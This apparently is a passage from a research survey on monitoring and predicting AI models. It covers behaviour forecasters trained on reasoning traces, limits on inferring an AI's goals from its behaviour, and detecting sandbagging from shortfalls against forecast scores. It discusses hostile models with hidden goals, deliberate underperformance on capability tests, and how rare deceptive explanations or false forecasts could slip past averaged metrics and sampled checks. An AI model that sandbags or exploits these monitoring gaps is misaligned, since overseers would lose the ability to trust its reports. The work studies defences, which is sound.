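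Training the two models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The explanations became specific and confident but were often wrong. In a test where users gave their opinion before asking a question, the trained Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to that opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of cases where it hadn't.

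How much training helps can also depend on the test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that would help a predictor. The predictor's score rose by 35 points when the question contained a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 points on more general changes to the question.

### Targets with a reason to mislead

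None of these targets had an evident reason to mislead the predictors. GPT-5.2, for example, had nothing to gain by misdescribing how it judged a patient's risk of diabetes. The results therefore don't show how a hostile model's explanations would affect predictions, a question *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open.

Its measure is also an average, so it could miss rare deception. Suppose a target's explanations were as helpful as GPT-5.2's in 99% of cases and misled every predictor in the other 1%. The predictors' accuracy would fall from 82.05% to 81.2%, and the normalized gain would fall from 34.7% to 31.7%, which is still higher than the gain for Claude Opus 4.5.

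A single misleading explanation would also be weak evidence that a target is hostile. Honest targets give misleading explanations too, so if hostile targets are rare, most misleading explanations will come from honest ones. The developer could learn more by checking whether misleading explanations are more common when the target would benefit from misleading the monitor.

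## Reasoning traces: a model trained to forecast another's behaviour

Many language models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Reading a trace as ordinary text can mislead a monitor, because models often leave out facts that influenced their answers, and changing the written steps often doesn't change the answer. Levy and colleagues therefore trained a model, called a Behavior Forecaster, to pick up any patterns in a trace that help predict the target's later behaviour, whether or not they make sense to a reader.

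The forecaster reads one trace and estimates how likely the target is to repeat its answer if it runs again on the same prompt. Developers can use this estimate to judge how predictable the target is on that prompt. The forecaster also estimates how much the answer depended on each part of the prompt, which could reveal that the target relied on something it should have ignored.

### Making the labels

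The labels come from running the target, so nobody has to write them by hand. To measure repetition, the researchers ran the target ten times on each prompt and labelled each run with the share of the other nine runs that gave the same answer. If seven runs answer "true" and three answer "false", each "true" run gets a label of 6/9, or 0.67, and each "false" run gets 2/9, or 0.22.

To measure prompt dependence, the researchers removed one part of the prompt at a time and ran the target ten more times on each shortened version. If c is the share of the original runs that gave a particular answer and c′ is the share after the removal, the label is (c − c′)/c, or zero if that is negative. An answer that appears in nine of ten original runs and three of ten shortened ones gives (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0.67. The researchers kept only prompts where one answer appeared in at least 70% of the original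 runs, so that ordinary randomness wouldn't look like an effect of the removal. The test prompts had an average of 58 usable parts, so labelling one prompt took nearly 600 runs, whereas the trained forecaster needs a single pass over one trace.

The prompts came from three datasets. The task in FEVEROUS is to judge whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, and in RuleTaker it is to judge whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. TreeCut contains maths word problems, some of them unanswerable. The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model with public training data. The second was the even smaller Qwen3.5-2B, which the researchers didn't test on TreeCut because its traces on those problems were too long.

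### Turning a copy of the target into a forecaster

The forecaster starts as an exact copy of the target. The researchers add a small network, called a head, that converts the copy's internal activations into forecasts instead of words. To forecast repetition, the head combines information from the whole trace into one number between 0 and 1.

Prompt dependence needs a separate score for each part of the prompt. The copy processes text from left to right, so its activations at the prompt can't reflect the reasoning and answer that come later. The researchers therefore repeat the prompt after the answer. The head scores each word or word fragment in the repeated prompt, then combines the scores within each part.

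They trained a separate forecaster for each question, adjusting the copy and the head together. Training minimised squared error for repetition and log loss for prompt dependence. OLMo's repetition forecaster was trained on about 21,000 traces, and each forecaster took at most a day to train on four processors.

### Trained forecasters against untrained readers

The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for the same forecasts. Both received the prompt, the trace and the answer, but had no training on the target's traces. The researchers tried three wordings of the request and kept the one that worked best for each model.

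The table gives rank correlations, which measure how well the forecasts put the cases in the right order. A value of 1 means the order matches perfectly, and 0 means there is no relationship.

| Target | Question | Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Repetition | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Prompt dependence | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Repetition | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
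| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Prompt dependence | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |

The forecasters did better in every row and, by the researchers' estimate, used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Their lead in predicting OLMo's prompt dependence was small but probably not due to chance. Their lead in predicting its repetition varied a lot between datasets. On RuleTaker, the forecaster scored 0.627, GPT-5.4 0.245 and Claude 0.069. On FEVEROUS, Claude scored slightly higher than the forecaster (0.607 versus 0.580), and on TreeCut even the forecaster scored only 0.140.

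Rank correlation also doesn't measure calibration. A forecaster that halved all its probabilities would keep the same score, so a developer can't tell from the 0.740 whether behaviour forecast at 90% occurs about 90% of the time.

OLMo did worse than either frontier model when it read its own traces without being trained to forecast from them. Its best scores were 0.159 for repetition and 0.226 for prompt dependence. The forecaster's advantage came from training on thousands of traces paired with what the target did on other runs, since being the same model as the target was not enough.

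### What the forecaster needs

Levy and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method for OLMo. They trained each version once, so small differences may be due to chance.

| Version | Repetition | Prompt dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecaster | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| Without the reasoning | 0.316 | 0.714 |
| Prompt only | 0.348 | 0.567 |
| Random starting weights | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| Frozen copy, only the head trained | 0.475 | 0.245 |

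Removing the reasoning substantially hurt forecasts of repetition. The paper says the same of prompt dependence, but its figures don't show this. On prompt dependence, the forecaster without the reasoning still scored higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude did with it. It had apparently learned which kinds of evidence tend to change OLMo's answers, and could apply this from the prompt and answer alone. Late-2026 evaluations, including the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), find that frontier models can solve more problems without visible reasoning, which limits any method that relies on reading it.

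The version with random starting weights had OLMo's design but began with no knowledge of language, yet after training it forecast repetition better than either frontier model. It is very unlikely to have followed the arguments in the traces, so it presumably used simpler cues, such as their length or recurring phrases. For repetition, familiarity with the target mattered more than general ability, as it did in chess, where networks trained on human games predicted people's moves better than much stronger engines did. But this version was worse than both frontier models at forecasting prompt dependence.

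The comparison also doesn't show that small models forecast better than large ones, because nobody trained GPT-5.4 or Claude on the target's traces. With that training, they might have done best.

### Familiarity with one kind of task

The forecaster's advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar datasets. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of the three datasets and tested them on the third, both before and after training them further on it. The last column shows results for the better of the two frontier models.

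| New dataset | Question | Before further training | After further training | Best frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | Repetition | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.607 |
| RuleTaker | Repetition | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.245 |
| TreeCut | Repetition | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.058 |
| FEVEROUS | Prompt dependence | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| RuleTaker | Prompt dependence | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| TreeCut | Prompt dependence | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.804 |

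The forecaster trailed a frontier model in five of the six rows before further training and led in five afterwards. But that training used new labels, and collecting them for repetition meant running the target ten times on each of 1,275 prompts. A developer can collect such labels for a new kind of routine work, but not for a situation too dangerous to try out.

Smaller changes hurt performance less. A forecaster trained on the other parts of FEVEROUS still outperformed both frontier models on claims about numbers without further training, but its score for repetition was only 0.311.

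General ability was also enough for some questions, as in Karvonen and colleagues' tests of edited prompts. In another test, by Levy and colleagues, forecasters saw a prompt containing a hint and predicted whether OLMo would have answered differently without it. Claude scored 0.768 without training on the task, while a forecaster trained directly on it scored 0.732. A forecaster that had first learned prompt dependence scored 0.800.

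### Whether to trust a copy

A forecaster that starts as a copy of an untrusted target starts with any hidden goal the target has. Unlike a weaker model, it also starts with all the abilities the target would need to pretend. Training changes the copy's weights, but Levy and colleagues didn't test whether this would remove a hidden goal, since their targets weren't known to have one.

The main argument for trusting the copy is that its job is limited. It outputs only numbers, can't act or write messages, and is rewarded in training only for accurately predicting what the target did. The developer can keep checking its predictions by rerunning the target on randomly chosen prompts.

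As with misleading explanations, rare false forecasts could escape such checks. Suppose the copy gives a false forecast in one case in 1,000, and the developer checks 1% of cases. Out of 100,000 forecasts, 100 are false, and the developer checks about one of them. That one wouldn't look suspicious, because even an honest forecaster with a rank correlation of 0.57 makes many mistakes. To trust the copy in rare, high-stakes cases, the developer would need separate evidence that the copy has no hidden goal. A test good enough to provide that evidence could probably be used on the target too.

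The developer could also start from an earlier version of the target, from before the training that made them suspicious. Some evidence suggests that a closely related model can be as useful as an exact copy. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

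But a forecaster closely related to the target might pick up the target's traits from the training data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave very small models a preference for a particular animal, then trained other models on number sequences generated by the first group. When both models had started as the same model, the second favoured the animal more than any comparison model did in 97% of runs, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those runs was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, the share was 19% and the median rise was 0.8 points. The risk could be smaller for a forecaster, because it learns to predict a score rather than to imitate the sequences.

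### Doing without a copy

The version with random starting weights can't inherit a hidden goal from the target. Using it instead of the copy lowered the score by 0.09 for repetition and 0.19 for prompt dependence. Levy and colleagues conclude that starting from the target is necessary for strong performance, but they compared it only with a random start. A developer would be more likely to start from a different language model that it already trusts, which they didn't test. Their results therefore don't show how much of the copy's advantage comes from being a copy of the target and how much from earlier training on language.

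The studies of cross-prediction disagreed about how much accuracy a developer would lose by using a different model as the predictor. In Li and colleagues' study, which used hints, Qwen3-8B's predictions of its own answers were exactly right 83.4% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of Qwen3-8B's answers were right 58.1% of the time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models trained to interpret a target's activations usually work better if they start as copies of the target. A monitor that reads only text may benefit less from this.

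A copy might also need fewer examples. In the study of Llama's features, after training on 0.8% of the data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, and Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own. A trusted model from another family might make up some of this difference if it were trained on plenty of labelled traces.

A developer could also train a trusted model on traces from many other models. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *OwlSight*, training a small Qwen model to judge whether a trace shows a particular behaviour, such as flattery or deliberate underperformance. The model doesn't forecast later behaviour, but it works on traces from models that weren't in its training data. Its score is the share of traces with the behaviour that it correctly flags, multiplied by the share of traces without the behaviour that it correctly clears, so 80% on both would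 give 64 out of 100. With broad descriptions of the behaviour, it averaged 66.8, compared with 55.1 for the best of four larger general-purpose models. For deception, though, it scored 46.1, while the best general-purpose model scored 64.8.

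## New situations: what past behaviour reveals about goals and later choices

When a situation is too dangerous to test, a monitor has no examples of it to train on and has to predict from what the target did elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far such predictions can be guaranteed, starting with the favourable case of a competent AI with a known goal.

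### The same record, opposite choices

The main example is an AI that chooses between treatments A and B to maximise the number of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1, and on unrecorded factors such as the patient's fitness and attitude to health. Patients fall into five equally common cases based on these hidden factors. In training, the AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works.

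The developer now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1. The AI's prescriptions will depend on its world model, meaning its internal picture of what causes what. The table shows two world models that fit the training data equally well. A 1 means the patient recovers.

| Case | Z in training | A, training | B, training | A, drug, model 1 | B, drug, model 1 | A, drug, model 2 | B, drug, model 2 |
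|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery rate | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

In training, an AI with either world model prefers B. Once the patients take the second drug, an AI with model 1 still prescribes B, while an AI with model 2 switches to A. An observer couldn't work out from more training data which model the AI has, because the models differ only in what they predict for cases 2, 3 and 5 when Z is 1, and these patients never had Z = 1 in training.

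The drug changes Z without making anyone fitter, so results from the training patients who had Z = 1 may not apply to patients who take it. B cured all of those training patients and A cured half, but they may have had Z = 1 because they were fitter to begin with, and B may have worked because they were fit.

The observer can still put limits on what the AI believes. In cases 1 and 4, the drug changes nothing. B works in both and A works only in case 4, so these cases give B a lead of 0.2 in the overall recovery rate. The other three cases make up 0.6 of patients. If the AI believes that A would cure all of these patients and B none, as in model 2, B's lead is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If it believes the reverse, B's lead is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. B's lead could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and because it could be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

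### Weak and strong predictability

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one option because some other option is better under every world model that fits the data. The AI is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two options, but with more, weak predictability may be enough for a developer if the observer can rule out the dangerous option.

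Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when the new situation fixes some variable at a known value z. It assumes that:

- the AI's world model correctly predicts the effects of every option in training, which the paper calls grounding
- the AI chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model, with utility between 0 and 1
- the observer can see this utility, and has records of every option, as they would if the AI had experimented before settling on one.

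Suppose the AI also sees some information c about the case. Let s_d be the average utility of option d in training cases with both c and z. Let P_d(z) be how often z occurred under option d, P_d(c, z) how often c and z occurred together, and

r_d = P_d(c, z) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)).

The AI is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of options d and d*,

r_d s_d > r_d* s_d* + (1 − r_d*).

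The left side is the worst case for d, in which it achieves nothing wherever the data are missing, and the right side is the best case for d*, in which it always succeeds there. If the left side is larger, a competent AI won't choose d*. In the medical example there is no extra information c, so r is the share of training patients with Z = 1, or 0.4. For B against A, the left side is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8. The difference is the −0.4 found above.

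The result depends on how much better one option did under the new condition, and on how common that condition already was in training. When r is the same for both options, r has to be above one half before the observer can rule anything out, however large the difference in success rates. With the success rates in the example, r has to be above two-thirds. This requirement is hard for a monitor to meet, because the situations that worry developers most are usually rare in training.

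Extra information about a case can weaken the guarantee. Suppose 70% of training patients had Z = 1, which would be enough to rule out A. If the AI is now treating someone with headaches, and only 7% of training patients had both headaches and Z = 1, then r falls to 0.07/0.37, or 19%. It falls this far because the theorem must cover the possibility that the second drug gives headaches to everyone whose blood pressure it changes.

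All of this concerns what a monitor can guarantee. A monitor with good reason to think model 1 more plausible than model 2 could still predict B, and would probably be right.

### Changing the assumptions

Few real systems satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues also examined what happens without some of them. A lead of −1 in the table means the training data provide no information.

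| Situation | B's worst-case lead over A | A's worst-case lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| AI's beliefs about training are slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI pursues a closely related goal instead | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| New patients, 90% with Z = 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about Z changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The last row follows from a general theorem. If the AI learns only that the causes of some variable have changed, no record of its behaviour can rule out any option. Knowing how common each value of the variable is among the new patients helps a little, but the theorem for that case gives a conservative limit, so it may miss some AIs that are predictable.

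Other general results cover an AI whose beliefs about training are only approximately right, and an AI that notices a difference between options only if the difference exceeds some threshold. For the second AI, the worst-case lead has to exceed that threshold instead of zero. Observing the AI in several environments improves the limits, for example if a hospital has already run trials that fixed some of the variables.

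The paper has a worked example, but no general theorem, for an AI whose goal differs from the one its developer measures. The AI in the table pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the developer's measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient. Without any assumption about how the AI's idea of health relates to the developer's measure, both leads fall to −1. Someone who fears that a target has a hidden goal usually can't make such an assumption, because the hidden goal may have little to do with what training measured.

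### An agent that takes requests

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a more encouraging result for agents that will pursue many different goals on request. Suppose the agent succeeds if it achieves either of two goals. A competent agent goes for the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choice shows which that is. By varying the goals, a developer can work out how likely each action is to lead to each result. If the true probability is p, the estimate is wrong by at most

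√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is how far, as a proportion, its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For p = 50%, a perfect agent and n = 51, the error is at most 10 percentage points. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one needs n = 101 to give the same guarantee. More capable agents therefore reveal their world models more accurately.

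The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If p is 1% and n is 51, the error can be 2 percentage points, twice the probability.

This doesn't contradict the medical example, because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the complete state of an environment whose rules never change. That excludes hidden factors like the patients' fitness. The method also requires an agent that sincerely pursues whatever goal it receives, which a developer can't assume of an untrusted model.

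### Inferring the goal

If the target's goal is unknown, a monitor can try to infer it from the target's behaviour, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the goal. They describe an agent as a goal combined with a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour.

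An AI that wants patients to recover and reasons well will prescribe B in training. An AI that wants them to stay ill will also prescribe B if it is so confused that it always picks the treatment that serves its goal worst. Their records are the same, but the second AI would start harming patients if the developer fixed its reasoning.

The second explanation sounds absurd, and one might hope to reject it for being needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Reversing both requires only a couple of extra instructions, so the confused AI is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one. Some even emptier explanations are also about as simple as any can be:

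- The agent has no goal and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce its behaviour.
- Its goal is to do exactly what it does.

Any program that specifies a goal and planner fitting the behaviour can also generate that behaviour, and adding a few instructions to it gives a program for either of these explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation a reasonable person would accept is more complicated than these. It has to specify, for example, that paying more for tastier chocolate is a preference but paying more after seeing an irrelevant large number is a bias. This part of their argument is weaker, because the reasonable explanation could contain a great deal of information and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest description of what happens in the universe. Even then, the reversed explanation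 would be nearly as short.

### More environments, or more assumptions

An observer can resolve some of the ambiguity by watching the agent in different environments. A robot that always goes to the room with the charger and the window might want either. If someone moves the charger to another room, the robot's next trip will show which one it wants. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an observer who chooses the environments well can remove this kind of ambiguity, and that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same result if the two environments differ enough, and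 shows that one environment is not enough.

The two later papers assume that the agent's mistakes follow a fixed formula, under which it chooses better actions more often. Without some such assumption, extra environments don't help rule out the reversed explanation, in which the agent wants the opposite and always chooses the action that serves its goal worst. That agent will go to the same room as the sensible agent wherever the charger is.

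Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for weaker assumptions that might be enough. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's goal in some of the tasks. Either addition excludes the reversed explanation. They then trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning, including its biases, and used it to infer the goal. With simulated people in simple navigation tasks, this worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracy worsened the results by more than the method improved them.

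These assumptions are easier to defend for people than for an untrusted model. Most people who miss a deadline wanted to meet it. A capable untrusted model is probably close to optimal at many tasks, but a low score could mean that it failed on purpose. Knowing its goal in some tasks requires confidence that it wasn't just behaving well while the developer was watching.

Some questions about a target's intentions cannot be answered from its behaviour, even when its utility is known. For example, under one definition, a decision about a person is fair if they would have fared the same had they belonged to another group, but nobody can observe how they would have fared. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of an AI's behaviour is consistent with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense.

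### How consistent language models are

The proofs allow for every world model and planner that fits the data, however strange. If real language models behave in regular ways, a monitor may do much better than the guarantees suggest. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested how regular they are by having nine models judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result.

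Each language model answered 16 prompts about each case. Some required a probability and others a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. A statistical model represented the language model's belief about each case as a single number between 0 and 1 to predict some of its answers from the others.

The 60–90% of variation mentioned earlier (an R² of 0.6 to 0.9) was for the most capable models on familiar kinds of question. For these models, R² was still about 0.6 to 0.8 when the wording of the decision, the subject or both were new. Predictions for less capable models were less accurate on familiar questions and lost more accuracy when the setting changed.

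Part of the reason is that weaker models respond to how a choice is presented. A model can be told to screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least one in three, offered a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, or told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. All three call for the same decision at the same probability. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would take the bet, while the strongest models were largely consistent. For the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

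A monitor might also need to see the target's reasoning from the run it is trying to predict. When two of the models reasoned about a case several times from scratch, about half the variation in the probabilities they gave for it came from differences in the preceding reasoning.

The stronger models were easier to predict in these decisions, which is evidence against the fear that models become harder to predict simply because they become more capable. But the decisions were single yes-or-no choices, and the predictor was a statistical model fitted to the target's own answers, not a weaker language model. The targets also had no evident reason to hide what they believed.

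### Preferences and hard tasks

Stronger models also seem to have more consistent preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they chose. A model is inconsistent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the tasks were questions to answer, such cycles were rarer in more capable models (r = −0.67). Some weak models tended to choose an option because of its position in the prompt, which can create cycles. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for work tasks, and the latter could be due to chance.

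A developer wouldn't always have guessed the models' preferences from their training. Nearly every model preferred answering questions based on what models write in their free time to answering questions that real people had asked. The models also ranked types of question similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models, so a monitor could predict many of a target model's preferences without knowing much about that model.

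More capable models may not be more consistent on hard tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into a consistent part, where a model keeps making the same mistake, and a random part, where its answer varies from run to run. The random share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, it fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

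A stronger model can be more predictable overall even if a larger share of its error is random, because it also makes fewer errors. If total error falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the random share rises from 50% to 80%, the random part falls from 0.20 to 0.08. But a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that no monitor could have predicted, and a random error is poor evidence of a hidden goal.

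Consistent preferences may also fail to predict behaviour outside the choices that revealed them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking fitted to each model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of its other choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks, framed as a competition in which the winner's sponsor would fund one of these outcomes. If the models cared about the outcomes as their choices suggested, they should have written better when the prize was one they ranked highly.

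The models did not write better when the prize was an outcome they ranked higher. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were able to write better, since work they wrote after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Learning the models' preferences almost perfectly would therefore not have helped a monitor predict how well they wrote.

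## Sandbagging: when a model scores lower than predicted

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability, usually on a test. Developers worry about this most in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a high score can lead to stricter safeguards. If a model hid such a capability, its developer might release it without enough safeguards.

*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is measured against the model's real capability, which may be unknown. A developer can estimate that capability by predicting the target's score from smaller models, earlier versions or results on related tests, then look for an explanation if the actual score is much lower. Regan's chess test uses the same reasoning to find players who do better than predicted.

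### How accurate score forecasts are

Weak models can make some of these forecasts. *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported that smaller models could predict whether a frontier model would answer a factual question correctly. Their larger follow-up, *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), had more mixed results. It trained simple classifiers on the numbers that small models compute to represent a question. Given one question that the stronger model got right and one that it got wrong, a classifier based on Llama-3-8B rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 83.4% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 64.3% of the time on MMLU, which covers academic subjects. Guessing would give 50%.

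The classifiers transferred poorly to other datasets, so a developer needs graded answers from the target to train them. If the target was already sandbagging on those answers, the classifiers would learn to predict low scores.

A target's total score can be forecast better using its results on other tests. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. When they hid half of a model's known scores and forecast them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points.

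They also forecast the scores of 27 new models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when one of the new model's scores was known, 4.8 with five known and 2.6 with ten. These figures count the known scores as forecasts with no error, which exaggerates the improvement. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a median error of 2.6 over all 30 implies a median of about 5 for the 20 real forecasts, assuming errors are normally distributed.

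Forecasts were less accurate when the target model had no close peer or when all the comparison models were much older. A model far ahead of its predecessors may have both problems, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that higher-scoring models were generally easier to forecast. The method also assumes that the target performed as well as it could on the other tests. If it underperformed on every test, its forecast would be lower too, and there might be no gap between the forecast and its actual score.

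Forecasts made before the target has taken any test are much rougher. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions, and asked what share of the benchmark the system would get right. Over 400 pairs of systems and benchmarks, the root mean squared error was 13 points, which is about as accurate as an estimate from eight of the system's graded answers. Over another 277 pairs, the error was 17 points, equivalent to an estimate from four answers. Nearly all the useful information came from the name. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, ranking systems by its forecasts was little better than ranking them by release date.

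In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 forecast the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from a description of each test. On tests reported in 2025, GPT-5's mean error was 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always predicting the average score.

### How large a shortfall has to be

Suppose a developer forecasts a score of 80% on a test of 200 questions and the target gets 70%. If the forecast is right, the standard deviation from sampling is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.83 points. The target's score is 10/2.83 = 3.5 standard deviations below the forecast, and a score that low would occur by chance about once in 5,000 tests.

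If the forecast has a standard error of 5 points, the two sources of error combine to √(2.8² + 5²) = 5.7 points. The same score is then only 1.7 standard deviations low, which would happen about once in 24 tests. A developer that runs 40 benchmarks should expect one or two shortfalls of this size from a model that isn't sandbagging. A longer test wouldn't help much, because the error in the forecast would remain. Even with unlimited questions, the score would be only two standard deviations low.

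The table applies this to the published forecasts. Their errors already include the sampling error in the scores. The conversion to standard deviations assumes a normal distribution.

| What the forecaster knows | Typical error | Standard deviation | A 10-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the target's other scores (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) | 4.6 points (median) | 6.8 points | 1.5 standard deviations |
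| The target's name and sample questions (Shan and colleagues) | 13 points (root mean square) | 13 points | 0.8 |
| A description of the test (Park and colleagues) | 14.8 points (mean) | 18.5 points | 0.5 |

The first row is probably optimistic, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos found more very large errors than a normal distribution would produce. With forecasts this rough, a shortfall of 10 points is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of any particular cause. If sandbagging is rare, most of the flagged models could be honest.

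### Finding the cause

A low score has several possible explanations, and a developer can check each one.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The forecast was too high | Forecast the scores of trusted models on the same test and see whether they also fall short |
| The format was unfamiliar | Ask the same questions in a different format |
| The target refused some questions | Count refusals separately, or test a version trained not to refuse |
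| The developer didn't get the target's best work (poor elicitation) | Try better instructions, tools and worked examples |
| The target underperformed deliberately | Compare its scores on the same questions when it does and doesn't think a high score has consequences |

Technical details can explain much of a 10-point gap. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software can shift a model's score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points, and that repeated runs can differ by 1 to 3 points. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) looked for models with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers on medical exam questions. Among the weakest models, it attributed these patterns mainly to difficulty with the format.

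Refusals can lower a model's score on tasks it is able to do. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 triggered a safety refusal in 20.9% of its trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Opus 4.8 then took over. Fable 5 scored slightly lower than the related model Mythos 5, and Anthropic attributed the gap to these refusals, not to a difference in ability.

According to *Sandbagging*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods, the company reviewed 1,000 test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview for signs of sandbagging. The 597 transcripts on biological tasks came from a version trained to be helpful without refusing, because the ordinary version was more likely to refuse those tasks.

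The check for deliberate underperformance doesn't need a forecast, because it compares the target's own scores with and without an incentive to underperform. *Propensities Please* gave models data-analysis questions, sometimes with a note that the questions were part of a dangerous-capability test and that models scoring too high would be retrained. If a model scores worse with the note than without it, the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain the drop. The developer still has to check that the note didn't make the model refuse to answer.

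A model may score lower than predicted without having a hidden goal, and behaviour alone can't establish that it has one. Taylor, Black and colleagues point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that flawed training can make a model underperform by accident. For example, a developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppress it.

### Scores below chance

Psychologists can test for faked memory loss by comparing a person's score with what guessing would produce. The person answers many questions, each with one correct option and at least one plausible wrong one. Someone who really can't remember will score about as well as someone guessing. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* explains that someone who scores significantly lower than that most likely knew the answers and chose wrong ones.

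Suppose a model gets 12 out of 100 four-option questions right. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3. A score of 12 is therefore three standard deviations below chance, and a model that was guessing would score that low only about once in 1,000 tests. The result suggests that the model knew many of the answers and avoided them.

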